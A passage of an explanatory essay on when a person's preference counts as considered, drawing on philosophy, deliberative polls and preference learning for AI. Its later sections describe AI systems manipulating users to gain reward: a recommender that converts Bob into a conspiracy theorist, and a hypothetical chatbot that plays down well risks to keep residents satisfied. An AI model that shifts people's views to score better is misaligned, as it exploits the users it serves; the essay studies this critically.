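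### How much a yes tells

Suppose a chatbot shows the resident a sentence about her view and she replies, "yes, that is what I think." How strongly her reply supports the sentence depends on how often she would have said yes to the opposite one. The results below assume that the sentence is equally likely to be right or wrong and that she would always accept a correct one.

| Share of wrong sentences she would accept | Chance that a sentence is right after she says yes |
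|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50%, about the rate in the Lund tablet experiments | 67% |
| 78%, about the rate in the Swedish election survey | 56% |

Her agreement is therefore always some evidence, but only weak evidence where her view is weak. An objection would be stronger evidence, because in this example she never rejects a correct sentence. Real people sometimes do, but their corrections still deserve more attention than their agreement. For the same reason, planting a few false statements can help to check an AI's summary of a person.

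Asking how sure she is of that particular sentence may help. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't correct the alteration. The researchers interpret this as people detecting the change without being aware of it. The lower confidence may also be partly because the altered answers were all close to the middle of the scale, where people tend to feel less sure.

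If the resident has no settled view, the sentence may be neither right nor wrong when she first reads it. She could agree with it because it seems reasonable, remember a week later that she had agreed, and treat that memory as evidence of what she thinks. If the chatbot then asked her again, she might agree more confidently, partly because of the sentence it had shown her.

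## What makes a preference considered?

The resident could become surer of her answer in this way without learning anything about groundwater, so a confident preference isn't necessarily a considered one. For her preference to be considered, she would also have to weigh the facts and objections properly, and accounts differ on what that involves. Some philosophers look at whether her principles fit her judgments about particular cases. Others ask what she would want if she knew all the facts. Political scientists who run deliberative polls look at how she reached her view and whether the process was fair.

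### Fitting principles to cases

The philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her judgments about particular cases with principles that might explain them. Where the two conflict, she changes whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until her judgments and principles agree.

Suppose the groundwater resident starts from the principle that people should be free to sell what they own. This principle fits her judgment that a farmer with an idle well may sell his pumping right to a neighbour whose crops need water. She then imagines a housing developer buying the right and pumping so much that three shallow wells nearby run dry. Her principle allows the sale, but she feels sure the sale would be wrong. She keeps that judgment and changes the principle so that owners may sell unless the buyer's pumping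 would dry out someone else's well.

Next she imagines that the farmer keeps his right and starts pumping again for a new orchard, and the same three wells run dry. At first she thinks he is entitled to pump, since he is only using what he owns. But she limited sales because of the harm to well owners, and they lose as much water when the farmer does the pumping. This time she keeps her reason and no longer thinks he is entitled to pump. Her principle now covers anyone who starts using an idle right, whether they bought it or owned it all along. She would vote against the measure if it did nothing to protect wells, and she now objects to the existing rules, which hadn't bothered her before.

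So far she has worked only with her own ideas. To reach what Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, she would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background knowledge such as how aquifers behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that Rawls doubted anyone could complete this process. In practice, he compared his own theory of justice with a few familiar alternatives.

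Rawls also restricted the judgments a person should start from. She should be reasonably well informed and calm, she shouldn't stand to gain or lose from the result, and she can drop any judgment she makes with hesitation. These rules suit a judge better than a voter. The resident's aunt, whose well once ran dry, has a stake in the measure, but she also knows better than most people what it is like to lose a well. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that the rule about hesitation is unnecessary, because weak judgments will probably give way during reflection anyway. The rule might also leave someone with an unformed preference very little to start from.

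People who build preference-learning systems sometimes use a looser version of the idea. According to *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture notes, the usual way to handle irrational choices is to model the well-considered choices that people would defend if someone explained those choices back to them. But many people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given, so being willing to defend a choice doesn't show that a person has compared it with her other judgments.

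### More than one place to stop

Even a careful person could reach more than one equilibrium. When the resident imagined the three dry wells, she could have kept her original principle and given up the judgment. She might have decided that well owners have no more claim to their neighbour's unused water than a shopkeeper has to customers who prefer a new shop. That view is also consistent, and it would lead her to support the measure.

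*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) used a computer model to test how often this happens. Each simulated person held views on some of seven linked sentences and alternately adjusted those views and a theory. The model favoured theories that accounted for the person's views and explained a lot with few assumptions, and gave a little weight to staying close to where the person began. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. When two simulated people started from different views and each had a single equilibrium, they reached the same one in 648 of 2,444 cases, or 27%.

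The 77% figure is probably too optimistic for real people. Nearly half of the starting points led to no full equilibrium, even though Freivogel had chosen the model's settings to make full equilibria common. Real disputes also involve far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties. Still, reflection ruled out a great deal. In another set of simulations, Freivogel tried every consistent starting view and found that typically about 870 of them led to just 22 different equilibria.

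Rawls accepted that a person might have several equilibria and that the course of her reflection could affect which one she reached. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to the point where two lines of thought separated and asking which decision now seems better. If neither does, both views may be justified. This reply is reasonable in philosophy but awkward for a county that wants to know how the resident would vote on reflection, because her vote may depend on whether she thought of the dry wells or the shopkeeper first.

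Practice at reasoning may not make people's judgments less sensitive to how cases are presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of moral cases affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Someone who knows about order effects can try to compensate, for example by going through the cases again in a different order.

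### What a fully informed person would want

On full-information accounts, a person's considered preference is the one she would have if she knew everything relevant, regardless of how she formed her actual preference. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned with great care. If the resident says yes only because she wrongly believes the wells will hold, her considered preference on these accounts is no, even if she never learns she is wrong.

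Brandt and Harsanyi were mainly concerned with what is good for a person, but a policy preference is often about other people. The resident might want to protect shallow wells even though her own water comes from the town supply. The idea still has a similar appeal for policy preferences. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that the idea ties a person's good to her own motivations, even if she would have them only in unlikely circumstances. An official who used this standard would correct the resident's mistakes about aquifers but would have to leave her values alone.

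It is doubtful whether anyone can correct a person's information without changing what she cares about. Full information would have to include what it is like to live with each outcome. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view that takes in the point of view a person would have in each of the lives open to her. To judge the groundwater measure this way, the resident would need to know how it feels to carry drinking water home every day, to sell an unused water right and retire on the money, and to move into a house that the sale made possible. Someone who had all this in mind at once might no longer care about the same things as the resident.

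David Sobel concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limitations such accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The resident's loyalty to her neighbours, for instance, may depend on her having lived in one place rather than fifty.

The philosopher Peter Railton's version offers a partial reply. He asks what the informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. A fully informed resident has no use for a hydrologist's report because she already knows what is in it, but she would want her actual self to read it. The informed self acts as an adviser, so she doesn't need to share the actual resident's tastes. A critic could still ask why the resident should trust an adviser who has changed so much.

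The objection is also weaker when the question is narrow. To form a considered view on the measure, the resident needs to know how far the wells would drop, who would buy the rights and what they would pay. She doesn't need to compare every life she could lead. But if the standard is relevant information rather than all information, somebody has to decide what is relevant.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed having a very capable AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would then act on those wishes where they largely agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. A forum post, *Against utilitarianism*, discusses Sobel's objection in connection with this idea. The objection seems relevant because the AI would have to decide how much to change a person before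 working out what she wants. If the resident could reach either a yes or a no on reflection, the AI would also have to pick one or treat the question as unsettled. She would have trouble checking its answer because she wouldn't have gone through the reasoning herself.

### Judging the process

On a procedural account, a preference counts as considered if the person holds it after a fair process of learning and discussion. Someone who has gone through this process can say what she now thinks and why, which an imaginary, informed version of her cannot do.

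But someone has to choose the materials. Suppose the county holds a weekend of discussion about groundwater, and its booklet describes only two options, free sales and no sales. Residents may never think of allowing sales with a limit on pumping near shallow wells, which is what the resident in the earlier example would have wanted. The booklet could give both options equal space and still push people towards a view they wouldn't otherwise have held.

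Organisers can reduce this problem by asking people on opposing sides to check the booklet, and by letting participants raise their own arguments and question the experts. They can't remove it, because everyone who checks the booklet may overlook the same option. But outsiders can read the booklet and point out what is missing, whereas they can't inspect what an imaginary person knows.

The best-known attempt to put the procedural account into practice is the deliberative poll, which the political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin developed. It surveys people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. Part of the reason for it, according to *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), is that a voter whose opinion is one among millions has little incentive to study a policy, but in a group of a dozen people her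 opinion matters to the discussion.

Before the event, an advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance. The organisers recruit a random sample and survey them as in an ordinary opinion poll, before they see the materials. Where possible, the organisers also survey a control group who will not take part.

The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. Each group has a moderator who is trained not to reveal a view and tries to make sure that the group covers the arguments on both sides. The groups also agree on questions for experts who disagree with each other, and the experts answer in front of all the participants.

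Finally, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again. The groups don't vote or try to reach a consensus, and the answers are confidential, so nobody has to tell the others whether they changed their mind. The organisers look at how each person's answers changed and compare the changes with those in the control group.

### America in One Room

In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues used this method in a national poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters, and 523 of them completed a weekend of discussion in Dallas. Another 844 voters formed the control group. On a scale of 0 to 10, the participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Many of the proposals came from presidential candidates, but the briefing materials didn't say which candidate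 or party supported each one.

Many of the participants' opinions changed, while the control group's hardly changed. The following figures come from the organisers' summary, the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond to use at 18 | 43% | 13% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47% | 74% |
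| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 45% | 25% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54% | 39% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 35% | 25% |
| Rejoin the Paris climate agreement | 64% | 70% |
| Pay public university tuition for students who can't afford it | 47% | 43% |

The two largest changes were on newborn bonds and a trade agreement. Many participants had probably not thought much about either, so the changes are consistent with their first answers being partly guesses. Fishkin and colleagues report that support for newborn bonds fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats. But opinions also moved a long way on immigration, which had been in the news for years. The share of Republicans who supported making undocumented immigrants first return home fell from 79% to 40%.

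Twenty-six of the proposals sharply divided the parties, with many people on each side giving the most extreme rating. The average Republican and Democratic positions moved closer together on 22 of these. The parties didn't always move towards the middle. On the trade agreement, for example, Democrats became more supportive and Republicans switched from opposing it to supporting it.

Participants also learned some facts. Their average score on seven questions about matters such as the capital gains tax rate and the number of undocumented immigrants rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point. That is about one more correct answer per person, which seems modest compared with the changes in opinion. Discussion probably caused much of the change in opinion. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested the parts of deliberative polls separately. In those studies,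 people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

A test of facts would miss some of what people learned in the discussions. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented, and their experiences became part of the conversation about immigration. On a full-information account this is a gain, because participants came closer to knowing what the policies are like for those who live under them. A critic could reply that it matters whose experiences happened to be represented. The sample included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part themselves.

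The comparison with the control group makes it unlikely that the week's news, or answering the same questions twice, caused the changes. Other people might not react as the participants did, because people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing policy may be unusually open to persuasion. A later article by the organisers gives some evidence against this. Before the event, the participants and the control group had similar opinions of people who strongly disagreed with them, and they differed on only two of seven questions about general political knowledge. However, the researchers who analysed the poll had also helped to run it and have long argued for the method.

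*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the results of deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's views.

### Ten months later

The later article, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020. The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. The participants' scores had moved much of the way back towards where they started, and the remaining difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group over the same period. An average could hide lasting changes on individual proposals, especially if people moved left on some and right on others.

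Voting intentions showed a different pattern. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among the participants and by 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend had made people more engaged in politics. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did, and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth listening to. But engagement had no clear effect on whether people intended to vote for Biden, and the shift in policy views during the weekend raised the probability by only about 2 percentage points, so neither explains much of his extra support. The result is also surprising because party loyalties are usually steadier than policy opinions, so it would be worth checking whether other polls find the same thing.

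Fishkin and colleagues don't regard the return to earlier policy views as a failure. They say a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think just after hearing the competing arguments, while the issues are fresh. Afterwards, people forget some of what they learned and go back to their usual friends and news sources. On this view, people's answers at the end of the weekend are the considered ones, and a government can treat them as the public's recommendation.

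That may be right for participants who forgot. But by July they had also lived through the start of a pandemic and heard months of campaign arguments, and some of them may have thought about the issues again. The poll provides good evidence that many policy views change when people learn about an issue and discuss it with others. It can't show that participants' views on the last day were final, because the later survey didn't distinguish people who had forgotten their reasons from people who had found better ones.

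If the groundwater resident attended such a weekend, she might arrive favouring the measure, leave opposing it because of the shallow wells, and favour it again by the following summer. The county would then need to ask her about the wells. If she remembered the objection and could explain why she now thought the benefits outweighed it, the county would have more reason to treat her latest answer as her considered preference. If she had forgotten about the wells, it would have more reason to rely on her answer at the end of the weekend.

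## How much can a system learn from unformed preferences?

The county could instead use preference-learning software, which would record the resident's answers of yes, no and yes without her reasons and predict her next answer. Its predictions could be as accurate as possible and still miss what she would want after thinking about the wells.

### From choices to scores

Software of this kind usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person chooses option A over option B:

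P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the scores, or utilities, of the two options, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A scores 0.85 more than B, it is 70%, and if A scores 2 more, it is 88%. Nobody can observe the scores directly, so the software finds the scores under which people's actual choices are most probable.

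If 70% of residents prefer a cap on pumping to a tax on sales, and 70% prefer the tax to a ban on sales, the model predicts that 84% would prefer the cap to the ban, even if the water agency never asked about that pair. Developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers.

When a resident chooses the cap half the time and the tax half the time, the model gives both rules the same score, whether she has studied them and found them equally good or has no view and is picking at random. The agency should treat these cases differently, since it could adopt either rule without disappointing her in the first case but would need to tell her more about them in the second.

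She may also have thought hard and still be unable to rank the two rules because they are good in such different ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap. A follow-up question can distinguish it from indifference. If the agency makes the tax slightly better, an indifferent person should now choose it over the cap, but a person with a preferential gap may still be torn. If she is still torn, no set of scores fits her answers, because the cap would have to score the same as both versions of the tax, even though the improved version must score higher than the old one.

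Uneven splits can be ambiguous too. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time may have a weak preference for A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) agree in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers can reasonably use such a preference. But the wording or order of the options could produce the same 75%.

### An average that nobody expressed

Suppose the agency asks half the residents whether owners should be free to sell their unused rights, and 65% say yes. It asks the other half whether owners should be free to sell even if neighbours' wells might drop, and 40% say yes. If the agency doesn't tell the software who saw which question, the software will estimate support at 52.5%, which neither wording produced. A million more answers in the same proportions would only narrow the margin of error around that figure.

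The agency might report this as a narrow majority, but the majority depends on which questions the agency chose. If it had shown the wells question to 80% of residents, support would have been 45%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the data the software receives, such as the framing of the question, the rater's income or the standard the rater was applying. The paper proves that when the software compares all pairs of options equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options.

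Suppose 55% of residents rank free sales first, a cap second and a ban last, while 45% rank the cap first, the ban second and free sales last. Free sales would beat the cap by 55% to 45%. But free sales wins 55% of its comparisons on average, while the cap wins 72.5% because everybody prefers it to the ban. The software therefore scores the cap higher and wrongly predicts that most residents would choose it over free sales. If the agency had left the ban out of the survey, free sales would have scored higher. The cap may well be the better compromise, but the agency would have chosen it because of its software and list of options, without anyone deciding that compromise should win.

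As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the software estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tried this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The software was not told which standard each rater had used, but its estimates were more spread out where the standards conflicted. The agency could use a wide spread as a warning that the 52.5% figure combines different things. It would still have to find out what they were and decide which framing, if either, was fair.

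### The accuracy ceiling

Even if everyone sees the same question, a person's changeable answers limit how well software can predict them. Suppose a resident says yes with probability p each time, regardless of what she said before. If asked twice, she says yes both times with probability p² and no both times with probability (1 − p)², so she repeats her answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best predictor always picks her more likely answer and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

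| Chance of a yes each time | She repeats her answer | The best predictor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

If p, her chance of answering yes, is 70%, her last answer matches her next one only 58% of the time. Software that always predicts yes, based only on which way she leans, is right 70% of the time, so it predicts her next answer better than her last answer does. To do better than 70%, software would need information about what was on her mind that day, such as an article she had just read about dry wells.

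Researchers can measure how often people repeat their choices, but this doesn't tell them exactly how accurately a system could predict those choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which 10 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and did so again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If they were equally changeable on every pair, they had an 80% chance of choosing the answer they usually preferred, and no system could predict their choices correctly more than 80% of the time. But they would also have repeated 68% of their choices if they had fixed views on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, as in Converse's account of survey answers. In that case, no system could be right more than 68% of the time.

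How strongly people said they preferred an answer partly predicted whether they would choose it again. They repeated 74% of their choices when they had called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

### GPT-5.4 chooses between two lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, compared a language model with people on a task where they could also estimate the highest possible performance. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of invented life stories, covering a person's work, family, income and age at death, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an American adult. They hadn't published the human results, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

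The next table puts the results on one scale. The figures for GPT-5.4 and for perfect knowledge are calculated from the correlations and the rate of random answering that Abdel Haq and colleagues report.

| Basis for predicting a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The life that most people prefer | 71% |
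| The same person's choice four weeks earlier or later | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of the person's preference | 85% |

The last figure assumes that everyone answers at random about 30% of the time and otherwise gives their real preference. If some people answer at random more often than others, the ceiling is lower, possibly as low as 74%.

GPT-5.4 predicted people's preferences better than other people did, partly because it was more consistent and partly because it was good at identifying which of two lives was more popular. It picked the more popular one in an estimated 86% of pairs when answering immediately and 92% when reasoning first, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Its accuracy in predicting individuals' preferences was close to the 71% that anyone could achieve by giving the same prediction for everyone.

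When the researchers added each person's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about their attitudes, GPT-5.4 changed many of its choices, but its predictions were about as accurate as before. The experiment therefore supports using a model to estimate what Americans typically prefer more than it supports using digital twins, which are models meant to answer as a particular person.

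GPT-5.4 also didn't reproduce every influence on people's choices. The order of the two stories affected people's choices slightly. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order affected its choices about five times as much, and in the opposite direction. It's also unclear whether the results would carry over to policy. Most readers of the stories had probably thought about work, family and early death, and people have written a great deal about all three, but far fewer have written about what they want done with unused groundwater rights.

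### Today's answer and the considered one

That table covers only the answers people gave at the time. A system could predict those answers perfectly and still be wrong about people's considered preferences.

In America in One Room, support for newborn bonds fell by 30 percentage points over the weekend. Software that perfectly predicted every participant's first answer would have been wrong about at least 30% of their final answers. More answers from before the weekend wouldn't have helped, because the people giving them hadn't yet heard the objections.

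The accuracy ceiling for today's answers doesn't apply to considered answers, which could be easier to predict. Suppose the resident wavers on the measure but firmly believes that nobody should lose their water because of someone else's deal. Software that had this belief in its data, along with the fact that the wells would drop, could correctly predict what she would tell a pollster today only 70% of the time, but almost always predict what she would say after reading the hydrologist's report. To make the second prediction, it would have to learn her reasons as well as her choices.

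### Values or surface features

Choices alone may not reveal those reasons. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An AI assistant might learn that the patient wants explanations or that the patient wants family doctors, because the choices fit both equally well.

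The benchmark tests whether language models learn a user's values or the style that accompanies them. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice between a harmless, informal tool and a fair, formal one. On average, the nine models followed the value 30% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. All nine were below 50%, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the value raised the rate, but it stayed below 50%.

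These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test is also a little unfair, because the choices fit both explanations and a careful person might have said there was no way to know. But the models leaned towards style, even though people in a separate check mostly agreed that the styles were shallow preferences and the values were deep ones.

When someone's preferences are unformed, a surface feature such as an option's position may be the right explanation for their choice. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the stockings furthest to the right. Software that learned to predict "the one on the right" would have been fairly accurate but useless to a manufacturer who wanted to know what shoppers look for in stockings. If the resident tends to pick whichever groundwater rule comes first on the screen, accurate predictions of her choices are just as useless to the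 water agency.

### Training people to fit the model

If people don't answer as the software assumes, developers can change the software or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer, using a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short routes and said which they preferred.

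A person can reasonably compare the routes by the points each has earned so far or by how far each departs from the best possible play. A detour for a coin may earn more points now, even though going straight towards the destination is better play. Software built on the assumption that people use one method will learn the wrong preferences if they use the other.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed two groups, of 64 and 65 people, the relevant number beside each route, and showed a third group of 50 no numbers. The displays made people's choices fit the intended method better, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. Teaching people the method beforehand also worked well. Changing only the question had weaker effects, which were significant for only some methods and settings. In a follow-up that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added in 2026, people who had learned one of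 the methods didn't apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired.

The researchers could say that they had changed only how people expressed their preferences, because they had set the value of every coin and move. Nobody can set the value of a neighbour's well. If the water agency trained residents to compare rules by total economic benefit, their answers would become more consistent and the software would fit them better, but the training might also give residents with no settled view the view they then reported.

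### Only as useful as people's considered preferences?

One could conclude from these problems that preference-learning systems are only as useful as people's considered preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that developers need to check whether people's answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict reversed on 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing any group of raters would reverse some close verdicts, but they also found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't cancel it out.

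A choice blindness experiment also suggests that raters often have little attachment to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers online and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. This doesn't mean 91% of their choices were arbitrary, because the swaps came after they had chosen, when they could no longer see the two answers side by side.

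Wu then reversed some of the choices in a standard set of training data and tested how well software could learn from the result. Reversing a random 10% lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, which a developer might not notice. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons lowered accuracy much more than reversing the clearest 30%. So guesses can do a lot of harm on close questions, where people are probably most likely to guess.

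One reply is that a system can repeat a question after a few weeks, reword it or reverse the order of the options, and give less weight to answers that change. These checks would have revealed the problem with the two framings. But if a resident always takes "fair" to mean "the same rule for everyone" when the agency means "nobody is worse off", her answers would be consistent and the checks would miss the misunderstanding. Someone has to ask her what she means, which is one purpose of the interview methods researchers are developing.

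Some evidence suggests that people's own words help a system learn their preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) studied 1,396 people who had said what mattered to them in a chatbot's answers and then rated answers from 21 models. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features, such as length, earned high ratings. Their written comments were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings.

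Another reply is that many shaky answers can add up to reliable information. This works for groups. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split people's ratings into random halves, and the two halves agreed almost perfectly (reliability of about 0.97). But 52.5% support for groundwater sales would be just as reproducible, since each random half would contain the same mixture of framings. Learning about one person is harder. Chen and Zheng found that people differed in stable ways, but with a typical person taking part in only six conversations, their estimates for individuals were poor.

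Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, more fundamentally, that a system doesn't have to aim at people's preferences. They point out that raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer meets a standard for a chatbot, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. They propose that developers aim openly at such standards, which should suit the system's role and which the people affected should negotiate. A general assistant would aim to do what a good assistant does. It would not assume that it knows a person's values, and when options are hard to compare, it would help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better.

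An assistant like this could help the groundwater resident before she had a considered preference. It could detect that her answers varied, explain what might happen to the wells and to owners, and leave the decision to her. People would still have to agree on what makes a good assistant, and they may not have settled views on that either. But debating one public standard at length is more practical than inferring every resident's considered view on every policy from their answers.

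The reply doesn't help the water agency, which wants to know whether residents would accept sales. So the claim is too broad if it covers systems that inform people or only predict what they will say in the next poll. It is much more plausible for systems that act on people's behalf. Better questions and more data can bring such a system closer to a view people already hold, but they can't reveal a considered view that nobody has formed.

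### When the system changes the preference

A system can also become more accurate by making people easier to predict or please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows him some anyway, it loses 100 points for displeasing him, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. From the third round, it scores more by changing Bob than by leaving him alone. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system is rewarded for satisfying whatever preferences he has at the time, which is roughly how developers train some recommendation systems.

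Something similar could happen to the resident if the agency's chatbot were rewarded whenever she was satisfied with its advice. It might learn that people who worry about wells are hard to satisfy, and play down the risk. She would end up content, and her later answers would confirm that the advice had suited her. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that what a user asks a chatbot next may partly reflect its earlier replies. A user's choices may therefore stay consistent over a long period because the system has influenced them.

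Rating chatbot answers raises a similar problem, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that software used to score answers in training sometimes favoured ones that could replace a user's judgment, but had no strong tendency to favour them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should satisfy, and found a flaw in each.

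| What the system aims to satisfy | Flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Their final preferences | Ignores any objections they had along the way |
| Their initial preferences | Can stop them from changing their mind, or push them towards a goal they will come to regret |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping them to improve on those, and can still reward influence |
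| Their preferences at each moment, without altering how those would have developed | May leave the system able to do very little |
| Only their immediate reaction | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One privileged set of preferences, such as fully informed ones | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set of preferences they might come to have, so that none is worse served than without the system | May rule out doing anything at all |

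The privileged set is closest to a considered preference, and it has the same problem as the full-information accounts in philosophy. The last option is the most cautious. It would prevent the system from converting Bob, because his original self objects. But it could also stop a chatbot from telling the resident about the wells, if one of the people she might become would rather not have known.

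*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Such a limit would slow down a system like Bob's, but it measures the amount of change and not the reason for it. An accurate account of the wells might change the resident's answer from yes to no in a minute, and a summary that left out the wells might change her neighbour's from no to yes just as quickly.

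## What does an AI summary do to a view that is still forming?

The neighbour's summary left out the wells, which is an example of selection, the choice of what a summary includes. A summary can also influence a reader through order, if it mentions the wells only after three sentences that make sales sound sensible, or through emphasis, as in the resident's own summary, which gave the wells only half a sentence. It can contain an error, such as a claim that county rules already protect shallow wells when they don't. It can also lead a reader to stop looking into the question too early. The resident might have asked a neighbour or opened the official guide, but once the summary has given her an answer and a reason for it, she may not bother, even if everything she read was true.

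Someone who knows the issue can guard against some of this. A well driller would notice how little the resident's summary said about wells, but the resident has nothing to compare it with. Every summary of a debate, a law or many people's opinions leaves things out and puts something first, so the practical question is how much this changes what people end up thinking.

### How often summaries change their source

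Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. For the news interviews, the rate was between 22% and 26%, depending on the model. Most of those changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions, and fewer than 1% of the news summaries changed a positive interview to negative or the reverse.

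The researchers also measured how close each summary was in meaning to the beginning, middle and end of its source. About 6% of the summaries were clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. That may sometimes be right, since an interview can start with its main point.

These figures are only a rough guide to what the resident would get from a chatbot today. The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 and early versions of Llama 3, and some of the apparent changes may come from inconsistent labelling by the model that judged them. The test also measures only tone, which is a small part of framing. A summary of the groundwater debate could be as neutral as its source, leave out the wells, and still pass.

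Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing the problems they measured, some of which worked. One was to summarise the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and give each a third of the space. This would stop a model from favouring whoever spoke first at a public hearing on groundwater. But the summary could still leave out the most important fact of the evening if it came from a hydrologist who spoke for two minutes out of three hours.

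### Errors and omissions in election answers

In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots and AI search tools voters' questions. NPR reports that 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Of the answers about how and when to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could have made someone miss a deadline or skip a required step.

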